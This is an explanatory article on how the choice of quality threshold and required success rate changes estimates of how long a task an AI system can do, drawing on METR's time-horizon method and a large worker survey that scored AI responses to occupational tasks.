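# Quality Thresholds in Scoring AI Work, and How They Change the Length of Task AI Can Do

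## What it means to say an AI can do a task of a given length

Researchers often describe an AI system's ability by the length of the tasks it can do, such as twenty minutes, two hours or a working week. This length is the time a competent person would take to do the same work, and the AI itself usually finishes much sooner. To produce any such figure, researchers must decide how good a piece of work has to be to count as a success and how often the AI has to succeed. Changing either decision can change the figure a lot, even if the AI stays the same.

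### One report, two verdicts

Suppose a company asks an AI system for a four-page report on why its deliveries ran late in the spring, a job that would take an analyst about three hours. The numbers are right and the main causes are there, but the writing is flat and the recommendations are thin. One manager needs the report for an internal meeting and accepts it. Another has to show it to the customer who complained, and sends it back. The managers want different things from the report, so they can disagree about whether it is acceptable even if both read it correctly.

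A scoring scale makes the disagreement measurable. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research group MIT FutureTech (the worker survey from here on), had experienced workers score AI responses from 1 to 9. A 7 means minimally sufficient, an 8 means the quality of an average worker, and a 9 means superior. Work that scores 7 or higher is usable without edits. Say the delivery report earns a 7. The first manager, whose quality threshold (the lowest score that counts as a success) is 7, would count the report as a success, while the second, whose threshold is 8, would not.

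This conversion loses information. With the threshold at 7, a barely adequate report and a superb one both count as successes, but raising the threshold to 8 turns the barely adequate report into a failure, counted the same as a report that is nonsense.

The threshold can differ from task to task. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, tests them mainly on software and research tasks. Many of these have a clear right or wrong answer. For those that do not, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets a separate pass mark for each task, chosen to represent human performance. For example, on seven machine-learning research tasks rated at eight hours, an AI had to match the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

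The required success rate is separate from the required score. Suppose the company orders a hundred reports, and 70 of them score at least 7 while 50 score at least 8. The success rate is 70% by the first manager's standard and 50% by the second's. Whether either rate is high enough depends on what happens to the failures. Half may be enough for someone who reads every report and discards the bad ones, but someone who mails them to customers unread will want a much higher rate. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) put the requirement at 98% or above for tasks where reliability is critical and errors are hard to spot.

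People confuse the quality threshold with the required success rate because both sound like a demand for better work. Two extreme cases show the difference. An AI that scores exactly 7 on every report has a success rate of 100% at the minimally sufficient threshold and 0% at the average one. An AI that writes a superior report half the time and one that meets no threshold the other half has a success rate of 50% at all three thresholds. The statement that an AI "succeeds 80% of the time" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what counted as success.

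### Why measure a task by human time

The percentage of tasks an AI passes means little on its own, because it depends on how hard the tasks are. Psychologists had the same problem with exams and developed item response theory, which uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate together. But the resulting scale has no natural unit. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) identify the central idea of METR's method as tying ability to a scale outside the test, the time humans take to complete the tasks. Most people find a length of time easier to understand than an ability score of 1.7.

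The substitution works only if AI systems find long tasks harder than short ones, which on average they do. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the logarithm of human completion time accounted for roughly 80% of the variation in success rates. This may be partly because long tasks contain more steps, each of which can go wrong. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete ten steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, and a hundred steps about 37% of the time. Real systems do somewhat better than this when they notice and fix their mistakes.

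To measure how long its tasks take people, METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of them, with instructions like those the AI received. It kept only the successful attempts and combined their times with a geometric mean, which gives less weight to one very slow person than the ordinary average does. For example, attempts of one hour and four hours combine to two hours instead of two and a half. By METR's estimate, the ordinary average would have raised its times by about 25%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026, found that taking the failed attempts into account raised the task lengths credited to AI systems by 28–47%.

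Some tasks have no usable human timing, so their length is an expert's estimate. This is true of 29% of the 228 tasks in the version of METR's collection that Nguyen and Fithian studied. Measured times are rarest among the longest tasks. When METR (2026) announced that version, it reported measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

Even an accurately measured task time depends on who does the task. When METR took a few real problems from its own software, outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code. The AI systems performed about as well as the contractors' times would have predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. A "two-hour task" in METR's sense is best read as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and an experienced insider might finish it much faster.

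The length of task AI can do also depends on the kind of work. METR reported that AI systems could manage tasks 40 to 100 times shorter when the work involved viewing a screen and operating a computer than when it involved software and research, partly because of the systems' poor visual perception. Among software tasks of equal length, Kwa and colleagues found that AI systems succeeded less often on "messier" ones, which have features such as a changing environment or limited resources. However, performance on messy and tidy tasks improved at similar rates.

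Multiplying a task's length by the same factor also doesn't always increase its difficulty by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for the AI than 2-minute tasks. They estimate that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

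Finally, a task's length has to come from one connected piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour math problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes the typical long task as closer to debugging a complicated system in which every repair exposes a new fault.

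### From odds to a curve

Researchers fit a curve that relates an AI's success to task length. The curve is easier to follow in odds than in percentages. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. An AI that succeeds on 80% of tasks has four successes for every failure, so its odds are 4. At 50% the odds are 1, and at 20% they are one quarter. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are about 1.39 at 80%, zero at 50% and −1.39 at 20%.

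The reason for the detour is that probabilities have a floor and a ceiling. A straight line that falls by ten percentage points with every doubling of task length must sooner or later predict a success rate below zero. Log-odds have no such limits. Researchers can therefore draw a straight line in log-odds and translate it back into probabilities, where it becomes an S-shaped curve that flattens out as it nears 0% or 100%. This is the logistic curve. With *p* for the probability of success and *T* for human completion time, the equation is

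ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α + β · log₁₀(*T*)

Here α sets the height of the curve, and β is its slope, the change in the log-odds of success when a task becomes ten times longer. The slope is normally negative because success becomes rarer as tasks get longer. Since the curve uses log₁₀(*T*), going from six minutes to an hour changes the log-odds by the same amount as going from one hour to ten.

A hypothetical AI system's odds of success fall to a quarter each time the task becomes ten times longer, a log-odds slope of about −1.39.

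| Human completion time | Success rate | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 80% | 4 | 1.39 |
| 1 hour | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 10 hours | 20% | 1/4 | −1.39 |
| 100 hours | about 6% | 1/16 | −2.77 |

The same drop in log-odds can lower the success rate by different amounts. This system's success rate falls by 30 percentage points between six-minute and one-hour tasks, but by only 14 between ten-hour and hundred-hour tasks, because it is already low at ten hours.

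The feasible task length is the length at which the curve crosses the required success rate. For this system, it is one hour if the AI must succeed half the time and six minutes if it must succeed 80% of the time. METR calls this length the time horizon and puts the required rate in front, so one hour is this system's 50% time horizon.

Raising the quality threshold lowers the whole curve. Suppose the invented system's results in the table came from the manager who accepts a 7, and that insisting on an 8 cuts the odds of success to a quarter of what they were at every length. Six-minute tasks now succeed 50% of the time and one-hour tasks 20%, so the feasible task length at a 50% required success rate falls from an hour to six minutes. Raising the required rate to 80% and keeping the threshold at 7 would shorten it by the same amount. With real curves, the two reductions generally differ,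 and their sizes depend on the slope and on how far apart the curves for different thresholds are.

An AI's success can vary widely between tasks of the same length, so its time horizon is not simply the longest task it can complete. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a short guide from a research group that tracks AI progress, uses almost those words before giving the exact definition. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, had a 50% time horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, according to METR, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If an employer repeatedly gives such a system the same two-hour task, the share of attempts that succeed may be far from half.

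### Where the time horizon came from

METR supplied the tasks, the timings and the curve, but the idea is older. Kwa and colleagues credit Richard Ngo with proposing in 2023 that AI be compared with people who have a fixed amount of time. A "one-month" AI, for example, would outperform most knowledgeable people given a month for the same task. Kwa and colleagues find similar concepts in 2020 reports by Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra.

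METR published the result in March 2025 in the post *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which made the chart of time horizons against release dates widely known. The 170 tasks took people between one second and 30 hours. Picking out a particular kind of file by its name took three seconds, repairing the input files of a molecular simulation took nine minutes, and making a financial testing program run much faster took eight hours. GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% time horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, reached about 110 minutes. Across the whole period, the horizon doubled roughly every seven months.

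Single points on the chart are much less certain than the trend. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. Choices in fitting the curve also affect the estimates. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one mistake had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

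These levels predate METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which appeared on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, puts the horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, and adds that most human times in the new task collection are estimates. The update also included work that no program can mark. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Being able to do a week of software work with a checkable result evidently does not mean an AI can do a week of work that calls for judgment.

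### O*NET and the rest of the economy

Most paid work is not software engineering, so economists studying what AI can do across the labour market need a list of the tasks people do at work. In the United States they usually use O*NET (the Occupational Information Network), the Labor Department's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. It groups occupations into families such as management, legal work, food preparation and healthcare support.

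Researchers use O*NET partly because it is broad and partly because other researchers use it. It links each task to the occupations that include it, so researchers can combine findings about single tasks into a finding about a job. Different studies can also examine the same tasks in different ways. Mertens and colleagues cite earlier work by Eloundou and colleagues, who had language models classify which tasks AI might affect, and studies by Appel and colleagues and by Tomlinson and colleagues, which matched people's conversations with AI to O*NET tasks to see what people used AI for. Neither approach shows whether the AI did the work well, which the worker survey was designed to find out.

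An entry in the O*NET catalogue describes a kind of task in general terms, so researchers need a concrete example, with the necessary facts filled in, to give to an AI. For the success-duration curve, they also need to know how long the task takes a human. The worker survey got those times from the people who graded the responses. O*NET also lacks the tiny tasks at the bottom of METR's range, such as typing a single programming command, on which an AI is almost certain to succeed.

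## How the worker survey grades AI output

Most tasks in the worker survey have no answer key. A tutoring plan or a hotel's shift schedule can be good in many ways, so the survey's success rates depend heavily on who graded the responses and what question they answered. Mertens and colleagues published their first results, based on 17,205 ratings, in April 2026 and an enlarged version, based on 60,845 ratings, on July 21, 2026.

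### From catalogue entry to test question

Mertens and colleagues started with all 18,786 task statements in O*NET. Many of these describe physical work, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 estimate how much time a text-only AI system would save on each task. They told it to assume that the worker had average expertise and that the quality of the work stayed the same, and they let it consider AI improvements likely to reach the market within 12 to 24 months. They kept the 11,768 tasks (62.6%) with an estimated time saving of at least 10%.

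A saving of 10% is a low bar, and many tasks that meet it could never be done by AI alone. The researchers gave GPT-4 the example of a scientific experiment in which AI helps document the protocol. They put the saving at 10–25%, though a person still has to run the experiment. Eloundou and colleagues used a 50% threshold in their earlier classification of O*NET tasks.

One of the entries that passed the screening reads, in full, "Assign duties to workers, and schedule shifts." GPT-5 turned each entry into six short scenarios, which Mertens and colleagues call task instances. One instance for the scheduling task describes a weekend at a 150-room hotel with an elevator out of order, a late linen delivery and a wedding on Saturday night. Each instance had to describe a single situation that an experienced worker would meet, in no more than about 150 words. The researchers also told GPT-5 to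 avoid anything resembling an exam question.

GPT-5 then screened the instances and rejected those that called for something other than text, lacked necessary information or covered too little of the original task. The researchers' example of the last problem was a home health aide helping clients to eat. An AI can write a procedure for this, but the researchers estimated that the procedure makes up no more than 10% of the real task. GPT-5 replaced the rejected instances in up to ten rounds per task. The researchers dropped 232 tasks for which it still could not produce enough valid instances. The final pool held 69,216 instances of 11,536 tasks.

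This screening made the instances possible to grade, but it probably also made them easier than the jobs they came from. At a real hotel, somebody has to find out that the linen will be late and that two housekeepers have called in sick. In the survey, the AI got these facts in the prompt. The instances also exclude work that involves opening and editing files or depends on a long exchange with other people. In *How will AI automation hit*, an article for MIT's business school, Murray quotes the study's lead author, Matthias Mertens, as warning against reading the success rates as the share of tasks that AI can or should take over today.

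### The models and the raters

The researchers collected responses from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. They chose a mix of sizes and ages, with 21 proprietary models and 20 that anyone can download. The models include some of the strongest systems of August 2025, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as well as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 and a version of Google's Gemma 3 with only about a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Mertens and colleagues classify about half of the models as having 100 billion parameters or fewer.

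An average over this pool therefore understates what the best models could do even in 2025. The leading models of the third quarter of 2025 succeeded on more than 70% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half, while the whole pool succeeded on 60% of tasks across all lengths. The survey includes no models from 2026.

Mertens and colleagues gave every model the same prompt and ran each on its default settings, so that differences in the scores would come from the models and not from the prompt writer's skill. The prompt assigned the model the relevant occupation and limited its response to 700 words, because each rater had five responses to read. The same limit applied to a restaurant bill that takes five minutes and to a nine-month training program for future supervisors that takes a person a week to design. The researchers told GPT-5 to write instances that a good response could cover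 in three pages, which makes the limit less severe, but a week's work would normally produce more than 700 words.

The raters came from Prolific, an online platform where people take part in studies for pay. They had to live in the United States, have an approval rating of at least 75% on the platform and have worked in the occupation for at least six months. In the April release, the experience requirement excluded 21% of the people who tried to take the survey. The researchers could directly confirm the work history of some participants, whose answers did not differ meaningfully from those of the others.

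Each participant picked a task from a list for their occupation and read one instance of it that GPT-5 had invented. Before seeing any responses, they said whether they understood the instance and whether it was realistic and representative of the task. If they answered no to any of these, they got a different instance. If they found the instance unrealistic or unrepresentative, the researchers also removed it from the pool for all later participants.

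Each participant then rated responses from five different models. The researchers did not tell participants that an AI had written the responses, which made their opinions of AI less likely to affect the scores. At the end, participants said whether they had enough information to judge the responses, and Mertens and colleagues used the ratings only if the answer was yes.

The July data cover 12,078 instances of 6,648 tasks, about 58% of the tasks in the pool. The 60,845 ratings amount to 12,169 sets of five, only slightly more than the number of instances, so almost no instance had a second rater. This affects comparisons between models less than the success rates themselves. An unusually strict rater marks down all five models alike, so the best of them may still get the highest score. But the strict rater also lowers the overall success rate, and there is usually no second score for the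 same response to compare against.

### Discarded ratings and the order of the responses

Mertens and colleagues discarded about 43% of the data they first collected and replaced it with new ratings. In the April release, the discarded share was 34.6%.

Some of the discarded ratings came from people who were not reading carefully. The survey contained four attention checks, questions that anyone paying attention will get right, and the researchers excluded the 11.6% of participants who failed more than one. They also removed people who hurried through the pages, contradicted themselves, gave implausible estimates of how long the task takes, or gave nearly the same score to everything.

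Most of these rules are easy to defend, since a person who spends a few seconds on a 700-word response has not properly graded it. The rule about repetitive scores is harder to judge. It screens out people who click the same number five times to finish quickly, but it could also screen out a careful rater who found five responses equally good. Excluding such people could raise or lower the success rate, depending on whether their scores were mostly low or high.

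The order of the responses could also affect the scores. Someone who reads an excellent response first may be harder on the next four, and someone who reads five in a row may be tired by the last. The researchers showed the responses in a fixed order at first, then randomized it from February 4, 2026, which let them compare the two groups.

In the April release, 12,930 ratings came from the fixed order and 4,275 from the random one. Mertens and colleagues fitted a curve to each group. At two and a half hours, the median task length in that release, the curves give success rates of about 60% and 61%. The curve for the random order was somewhat flatter. The researchers also estimated how much a response's position affected its score, and correcting the fixed-order ratings for this effect produced almost the same curve. The order of the responses therefore seems to have had little effect on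 the overall success rate.

### The nine-point scale and the imagined manager

Participants scored each response from 1 to 9 according to how a hypothetical manager would view it. A score of 1 means that the work has to start again from scratch. The scores fall into five bands:

| Score | Meaning | What happens to the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Not useful | Someone redoes most or all of it |
| 4–6 | Useful with edits | Someone corrects or improves it before use |
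| 7 | Minimally sufficient | It goes out as it is and meets the minimum requirements |
| 8 | Average-worker quality | It goes out as it is and matches an average worker |
| 9 | Superior | It goes out as it is and beats an average worker |

Up to 7 on the scale, a higher score means that a person has less left to do. From 7 upwards, nothing is left to do, and a higher score means that the work compares better with what a human worker would have produced. Raising the quality threshold from 6 to 7 therefore changes whether the employer needs someone to edit the work, while raising it from 7 to 8 changes only how good the unedited work must be.

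Mertens and colleagues use a score of 7 as their main threshold for whether AI could automate a task. Work at this level is below the average worker's standard. A manager would accept it, even though most of the staff would have done it better. Every workplace produces some work like this, but an employer might not be able to run a department on it, so the researchers also report results for thresholds of 8 and 9.

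The survey asks workers to predict whether an imaginary manager would accept the work, which makes their rating less a matter of taste. If a researcher asks an accountant whether a memo is good, the accountant may mark it down because they would have written it differently, or rate it generously because they can see how to fix it. Most employees know from experience which work managers accept and which they send back. Using an imaginary manager also saves the researchers the expense of finding real ones for thousands of different tasks.

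The drawback is that each rater imagines a different manager. A rater who has worked for a demanding manager may give a 6 to a response that someone from a more relaxed office would give a 7, which is the difference between failing and passing at the main threshold. A real manager might also read more carefully than an imagined one, because they may have to answer later for approving a faulty document.

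### A restaurant bill

In one of the shortest tasks in the survey, a single wrong price can make otherwise good work fail. The catalogue entry is "Prepare checks that itemize and total meal costs and sales taxes." In the instance GPT-5 wrote, a restaurant's payment system has failed, and the AI has to write out three separate bills for a party of five. This would take a person about five minutes.

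The arithmetic is simple, but several rules apply. Food carries 8% tax and alcohol 10%. Appetizers are half price before 6 p.m., so a $12 plate of calamari costs $6. Two of the bills split this plate, so each should show $3. The manager has made the nachos free, and one guest has a $15 gift card.

Mertens and colleagues reproduce two AI responses, one good and one bad. In the bad one, the AI charged $6 for each half of the calamari, as if the guests had ordered two plates.

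| Bill | Good response | Bad response |
|---|---|---|
| A: burger, pasta, two cocktails, half the calamari | $59.84 | $63.08 |
| B: salmon, free nachos, $15 gift card | $8.76 | $8.76 |
| C: beer, half the calamari | $9.84 | $13.08 |

Bills A and C are each $3.24 too high, which is $3 for the calamari and 24 cents for the tax on it. Almost everything else in the bad response is right. It has the correct price for six of the eight items, the correct tax rates for food and alcohol, no charge for the nachos and the correct deduction for the gift card. But the wrong price also makes the food subtotal, tax and total wrong on both bills, so one mistake produces eight wrong numbers. The participant who rated the response noted that it contained factual errors.

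Mertens and colleagues do not give the scores for the two bills. By the scale's definitions, though, the bad response should get no more than a 6, because someone has to correct it before it reaches the table. A waiter who noticed the mistake could fix it in a minute or two and would still have saved some time, so the response is useful with edits, but it fails at a quality threshold of 7.

The strictness makes sense if nobody checks the bills. The party would then pay $6.48 too much, and the guests who had only a beer and half the calamari would pay about a third more than they owed. A grader who gave credit for each correct item would have scored the bill at 75%. That score would fairly describe the AI's arithmetic, but the restaurant couldn't use it to decide whether to hand the bills to its customers.

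A bill is unusual because little is left to improve once it is correct. A clearer layout might raise it from a 7 to an 8, but it is hard to imagine a brilliant bill. The hotel schedule leaves more room for differences in quality. The hotel's manager limited working hours for the weekend to 760 and required 12 hours of rest between shifts. In the weaker of two responses, the AI said the schedule met these rules but did not show the hours.

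The shifts in that schedule add up to 402 hours, well under the limit, but the manager would have to do the sum to find this out. The manager also could not check the rest periods, because the schedule gave only the number of staff on each shift. The better response listed the hours for each person or group, 514 in total. It also named everyone at the front desk and in facilities and security, so the manager could follow each of them from day to day, but it left most of the housekeepers unnamed. The participant described the weaker schedule as confusing and said it missed steps. Unlike the bill, which failed because it was wrong, the schedule was weak largely because it left the reader so much work.

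### How many responses passed

Across all 41 models and all tasks, 60% of responses scored at least 7, 49.7% at least 8, and 27% scored 9. Enlarging the sample barely changed these rates. The April release also had a 60% success rate at the threshold of 7, and the mean score moved only from 6.88 to 6.92. The rates do depend on which models were tested, and none of them is newer than August 2025.

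The rates also vary with the kind of work. At a threshold of 7, Mertens and colleagues found the lowest success rate in legal work, at 49.8%, and the highest in installation, maintenance and repair, at 69%. The repair figure covers only tasks that a person can do in writing, because the screening had removed the physical ones. Both figures are also uncertain because the groups are small. In April, the repair rate was 72.5%, based on 120 ratings, and the legal rate was 46.8%, based on 250.

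The three overall rates overlap, because a response that scores 9 also counts as a success at 7 and 8. Subtracting each rate from the one before it gives the share of responses at each score. 10.3% scored exactly 7 (60 − 49.7), 22.7% scored exactly 8 (49.7 − 27), and 27% scored 9.

Of the responses that an employer could use without edits, about one in six scored a 7 (minimally sufficient) and 45% scored a 9 (superior). Raising the quality threshold from minimally sufficient to average (8) therefore eliminates about a sixth of the successes. Raising it again to superior eliminates nearly half of those that remain. Even the first increase can greatly shorten the feasible task length, because the success rate falls so slowly as tasks get longer.

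Most of the 40% of responses that failed at 7 still had some value. Mertens and colleagues report that the 10th percentile of the scores was 4, so at most 10% of the responses scored below 4 and at least 30% scored 4, 5 or 6. For the overall mean to be 6.92, the failed responses must have averaged about 4.9, near the middle of the range for work that is useful with edits.

The line between a 6 and a 7 has a large effect on how capable the AI appears. If an employer counts any response that helps the worker as a success, the success rate is at least 90%. This rate applies when the AI gives the worker a draft to start from, provided that correcting the draft takes less time than writing it. If the AI has to replace the worker's effort on the task entirely, its response must be usable as it stands, and the rate is 60%.

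## How feasible task length shrinks as the quality threshold rises

The survey's overall success rates of 60%, 49.7% and 27% combine tasks of every length. To separate the effect of length, Mertens and colleagues fitted a curve of success rate against task duration for each quality threshold. Raising the threshold from minimally sufficient to average lowers the curve by about ten percentage points. If the required success rate is 50%, the same change cuts the feasible task length from about 100 hours to less than three.

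### The three curves

Each curve uses all 60,845 ratings and all 41 models. *T* is the human completion time in minutes.

| Quality threshold | Log-odds of success |
|---|---|
| 7 or more (minimally sufficient) | 1.02 − 0.27 · log₁₀(*T*) |
| 8 or more (average) | 0.57 − 0.26 · log₁₀(*T*) |
| 9 (superior) | −0.52 − 0.21 · log₁₀(*T*) |

The first number in each formula, the intercept, is the log-odds of success on a one-minute task, although the survey has no tasks that short. The second number is the slope.

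The results that follow depend on measuring *T* in minutes, not hours. The median task in the July data takes 165 minutes, or 2.75 hours. Putting 165 into the three formulas gives success rates of 60%, 50% and 27%, almost exactly the overall rates. Putting in 2.75 would give 71% at the lowest threshold, which is much too high.

The curves predict these success rates for a quarter of an hour's work, a working day and a working week:

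| Human completion time | Minimally sufficient | Average | Superior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 67% | 57% | 32% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 47% | 25% |
| 40 hours | 53% | 42% | 23% |

At the lowest threshold, the success rate is only 14 percentage points lower for a 40-hour task than for a 15-minute one, even though the task is 160 times as long. Mertens and colleagues found much the same without the logistic curve. They grouped the tasks by length and fitted a straight line to the groups' average success rates, which fell by about five or six points for every tenfold increase in length.

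The gap between minimally sufficient and superior narrows slightly as tasks get longer, from 35 points for 15-minute tasks to 30 points for 40-hour tasks. Nearly all of this narrowing is between average and superior, while the gap between minimally sufficient and average stays at about ten points.

An employer who moves to longer tasks should expect somewhat more failures, but the work that passes will be nearly as good. Of the responses that pass at a threshold of 7, the curves imply that 47% are superior on 15-minute tasks and 43% on 40-hour tasks.

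### From a curve to a length

To find the feasible task length from a curve, write *L* for the log-odds of the required success rate, put *L* on the left of the curve's equation and solve for *T*. With α for the intercept and |β| for the size of the slope without its minus sign, the result is

log₁₀(*T*) = (α − *L*) / |β|

At a required rate of 50%, *L* is zero, and the calculation is just the intercept divided by the size of the slope.

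| Quality threshold | α / \|β\| | Feasible task length at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 1.02 / 0.27 = 3.78 | about 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours |
| Average | 0.57 / 0.26 = 2.19 | about 156 minutes, or 2.6 hours |
| Superior | −0.52 / 0.21 = −2.48 | about a fifth of a second |

The last row means that the fitted success rate for superior work is below 50% at every length in the survey, so no task length is feasible at this threshold. Higher required rates make *L* positive and shorten the other two lengths.

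Mertens and colleagues did not publish these lengths, which are calculated here from rounded coefficients. An intercept printed as 1.02 could be anything from 1.015 to 1.025, and a slope printed as 0.27 anything from 0.265 to 0.275, so the minimally sufficient length could be anywhere from 82 to 123 hours. For average work, the range is 2.3 to 3.0 hours.

An appendix to the survey gives the minimally sufficient curve to three decimals, with an intercept of 1.017 and a slope of −0.269, which puts the task length at 101 hours. Dividing this by the range of task lengths for average work gives a 34-fold to 45-fold reduction, so "about forty-fold" is as precise as the printed numbers allow.

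Sampling error adds more uncertainty. The slope's standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary between samples, is 0.017. If the success rate on the median task stays at 60% and the true slope is within two standard errors of the estimate, the minimally sufficient length could be anywhere from 67 to about 170 hours. Across that range of slopes, the predicted success rate on an eight-hour task changes by less than one percentage point.

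The survey also has few tasks near the 100-hour crossing. In the April release, 90% of tasks took 30 hours or less. METR has a similar problem with its own tests, and in May 2026 it added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The 2.6-hour figure for average work is more reliable because it is close to the median task length.

Mertens and colleagues published one pair of task lengths that shows the same pattern, in the April release and only for the leading models of the second quarter of 2024. These models could manage tasks of roughly three hours at the minimally sufficient threshold and nine minutes at the average one, a twentyfold reduction. They did not reach 50% at the superior threshold at any task length.

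### Why ten points cost so much length

When an employer raises the threshold from 7 to 8, the AI's success rate falls by about ten percentage points. Each tenfold cut in task length recovers only about six points, so restoring the original success rate would require tasks around forty times shorter.

The same reasoning in log-odds gives an exact rule. If two curves have the same slope, subtracting one crossing point from the other leaves only the difference between the intercepts, divided by the size of the slope. Undoing the logarithm gives the factor by which the feasible task length shrinks:

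shrinkage = 10^(change in intercept / |slope|)

Raising the threshold from minimally sufficient to average lowers the intercept by 0.45, from 1.02 to 0.57. With a slope of −0.27, the exponent is 0.45 / 0.27 = 1.67, and the feasible task length shrinks about 46-fold. The actual reduction is a little smaller because the curve for average work is slightly flatter. If the slopes were equal, the factor would be the same at every required success rate, because that rate does not appear in the formula.

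How much the feasible task length shrinks depends heavily on the slope. Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's data and got a slope of −1.08, four times as steep as their own, perhaps partly because METR's tasks have more clear-cut answers. With that slope, a drop of 0.45 in the intercept shrinks the length only about 2.6-fold. A feasible length of 100 hours would fall to 38 hours with the steeper slope and to about 2.2 hours with the flatter one.

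This comparison keeps the drop fixed to isolate the effect of the slope. It does not predict what would happen if METR raised its own pass marks, because stricter grading of software might lower the curve by much more or much less than 0.45.

The forty-fold drop in feasible task length reflects a difference of only about ten percentage points in the success rate. As tasks lengthen from 2.6 to 100 hours, the success rate falls from about 60% to 50% at the minimally sufficient threshold, and from 50% to 40% at the average one. An employer who assigns the AI only tasks with at least a 50% success rate has to give up all the tasks in this range when the threshold rises. An employer who checks every response and keeps the good ones would see one more failure in every ten.

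The 100-hour figure also makes the AI sound more reliable on short tasks than it is. On the same curve, it fails on 37% of one-hour tasks, and on 47% when the threshold is average quality.

### Why success rates are steadier than lengths

Mertens and colleagues prefer to report how the success rate changes at a fixed task length, instead of how the length changes at a fixed success rate. They give the extreme case of an almost flat curve of success rate against task length. If the curve moves up very slightly, the AI can do hardly any more work than before, but the point where the curve crosses 50% may move a very long way, and a measure based on length would then show very large progress.

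Near a 50% success rate, one percentage point is worth about 0.04 in log-odds. That changes the feasible task length by about 40% with the survey's slope and by about 9% with METR's. A one-point error is small for a survey, but with the survey's slope, reporting a success rate of 60% instead of 61% could produce a task length of 100 hours when it should be 140.

Enlarging the survey had this effect. In the April release, the minimally sufficient curve had an intercept of 1.09 and a slope of −0.31, which gives a feasible task length of about 55 hours. The July curve gives 100 hours, although the list of models and the overall success rate of 60% had not changed, and the predicted success rate on eight-hour tasks had risen only from 56% to 57%. Anyone who looked only at the feasible task length would have thought that the length of task AI could do had nearly doubled in three months.

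Comparing the two ways of ordering the responses provides a second test. In the July data, the curves for the fixed and random orders give similar success rates on the median task (59% and 61%) but very different feasible task lengths (30 hours and 165 hours).

When the slope is close to zero, the estimated feasible task length is meaningless. In the April release, the slope for food preparation and serving was −0.01, with a success rate of 65.5%. At that slope, a task would have to be about 10⁶⁴ times longer than a typical one before the success rate fell to 50%. The standard error was 0.17, so the true slope could easily be steep enough to give an ordinary length. The ratings therefore provide a useful success rate for this kind of work, but they can't be used to estimate a feasible task length.

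The problem can also arise with METR's data. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on LessWrong, proposes a variant of the time horizon, defined as the task length at which the AI's success curve crosses the human one. The human curve also falls, because METR's paid testers failed more often on longer tasks. The crossing point is the difference between the curves' intercepts divided by the difference between their slopes. For Claude Opus 4.5 the slopes were almost equal, so the division gave 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The post warns against over-interpreting this. Assuming that better-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks reduced the figure to 35.9 minutes.

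METR's standard measure is much less fragile than this, but it can still fall when a model's results improve. METR (2026) rescored Claude Opus 4.6's results, counting every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve. Without them, it fell more steeply and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

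METR also tried leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the collection. Most models' 50% horizons moved by only 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because it had done well on a handful of the excluded machine-learning research tasks. Its horizon was the closest to the length of METR's longest tasks, where there are few results to constrain the fitted curve.

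For work like that in the survey, a table of success rates at a few stated lengths is therefore a better summary than a single length. Researchers can make the table without choosing a required success rate, and its numbers change little when the slope changes. When researchers do report lengths, Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading them alongside diagnostic plots, which help show whether human completion time is a good measure of difficulty for the AI.

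### What a length is still good for

One weakness of a success rate is that it cannot exceed 100%. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes task length as an unbounded measure derived from a bounded one, the error rate, and notes that either may be more useful depending on the circumstances. When a task is a chain of independent steps, an AI that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 in a row. If it gets each step right 99.5% of the time, that number doubles to about 138. The success rate per step rises by only half a percentage point, but the chance of completing a hundred steps in a row rises from about 37% to 61%.

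The survey's tasks do not behave like such chains. If a 40-hour task were a chain of 160 independent 15-minute tasks, each with a 67% chance of success, the chance of completing them all would be practically zero, but the curve gives 53%. Length is a more natural summary for the debugging and research tasks that METR uses, where an early mistake can ruin everything after it.

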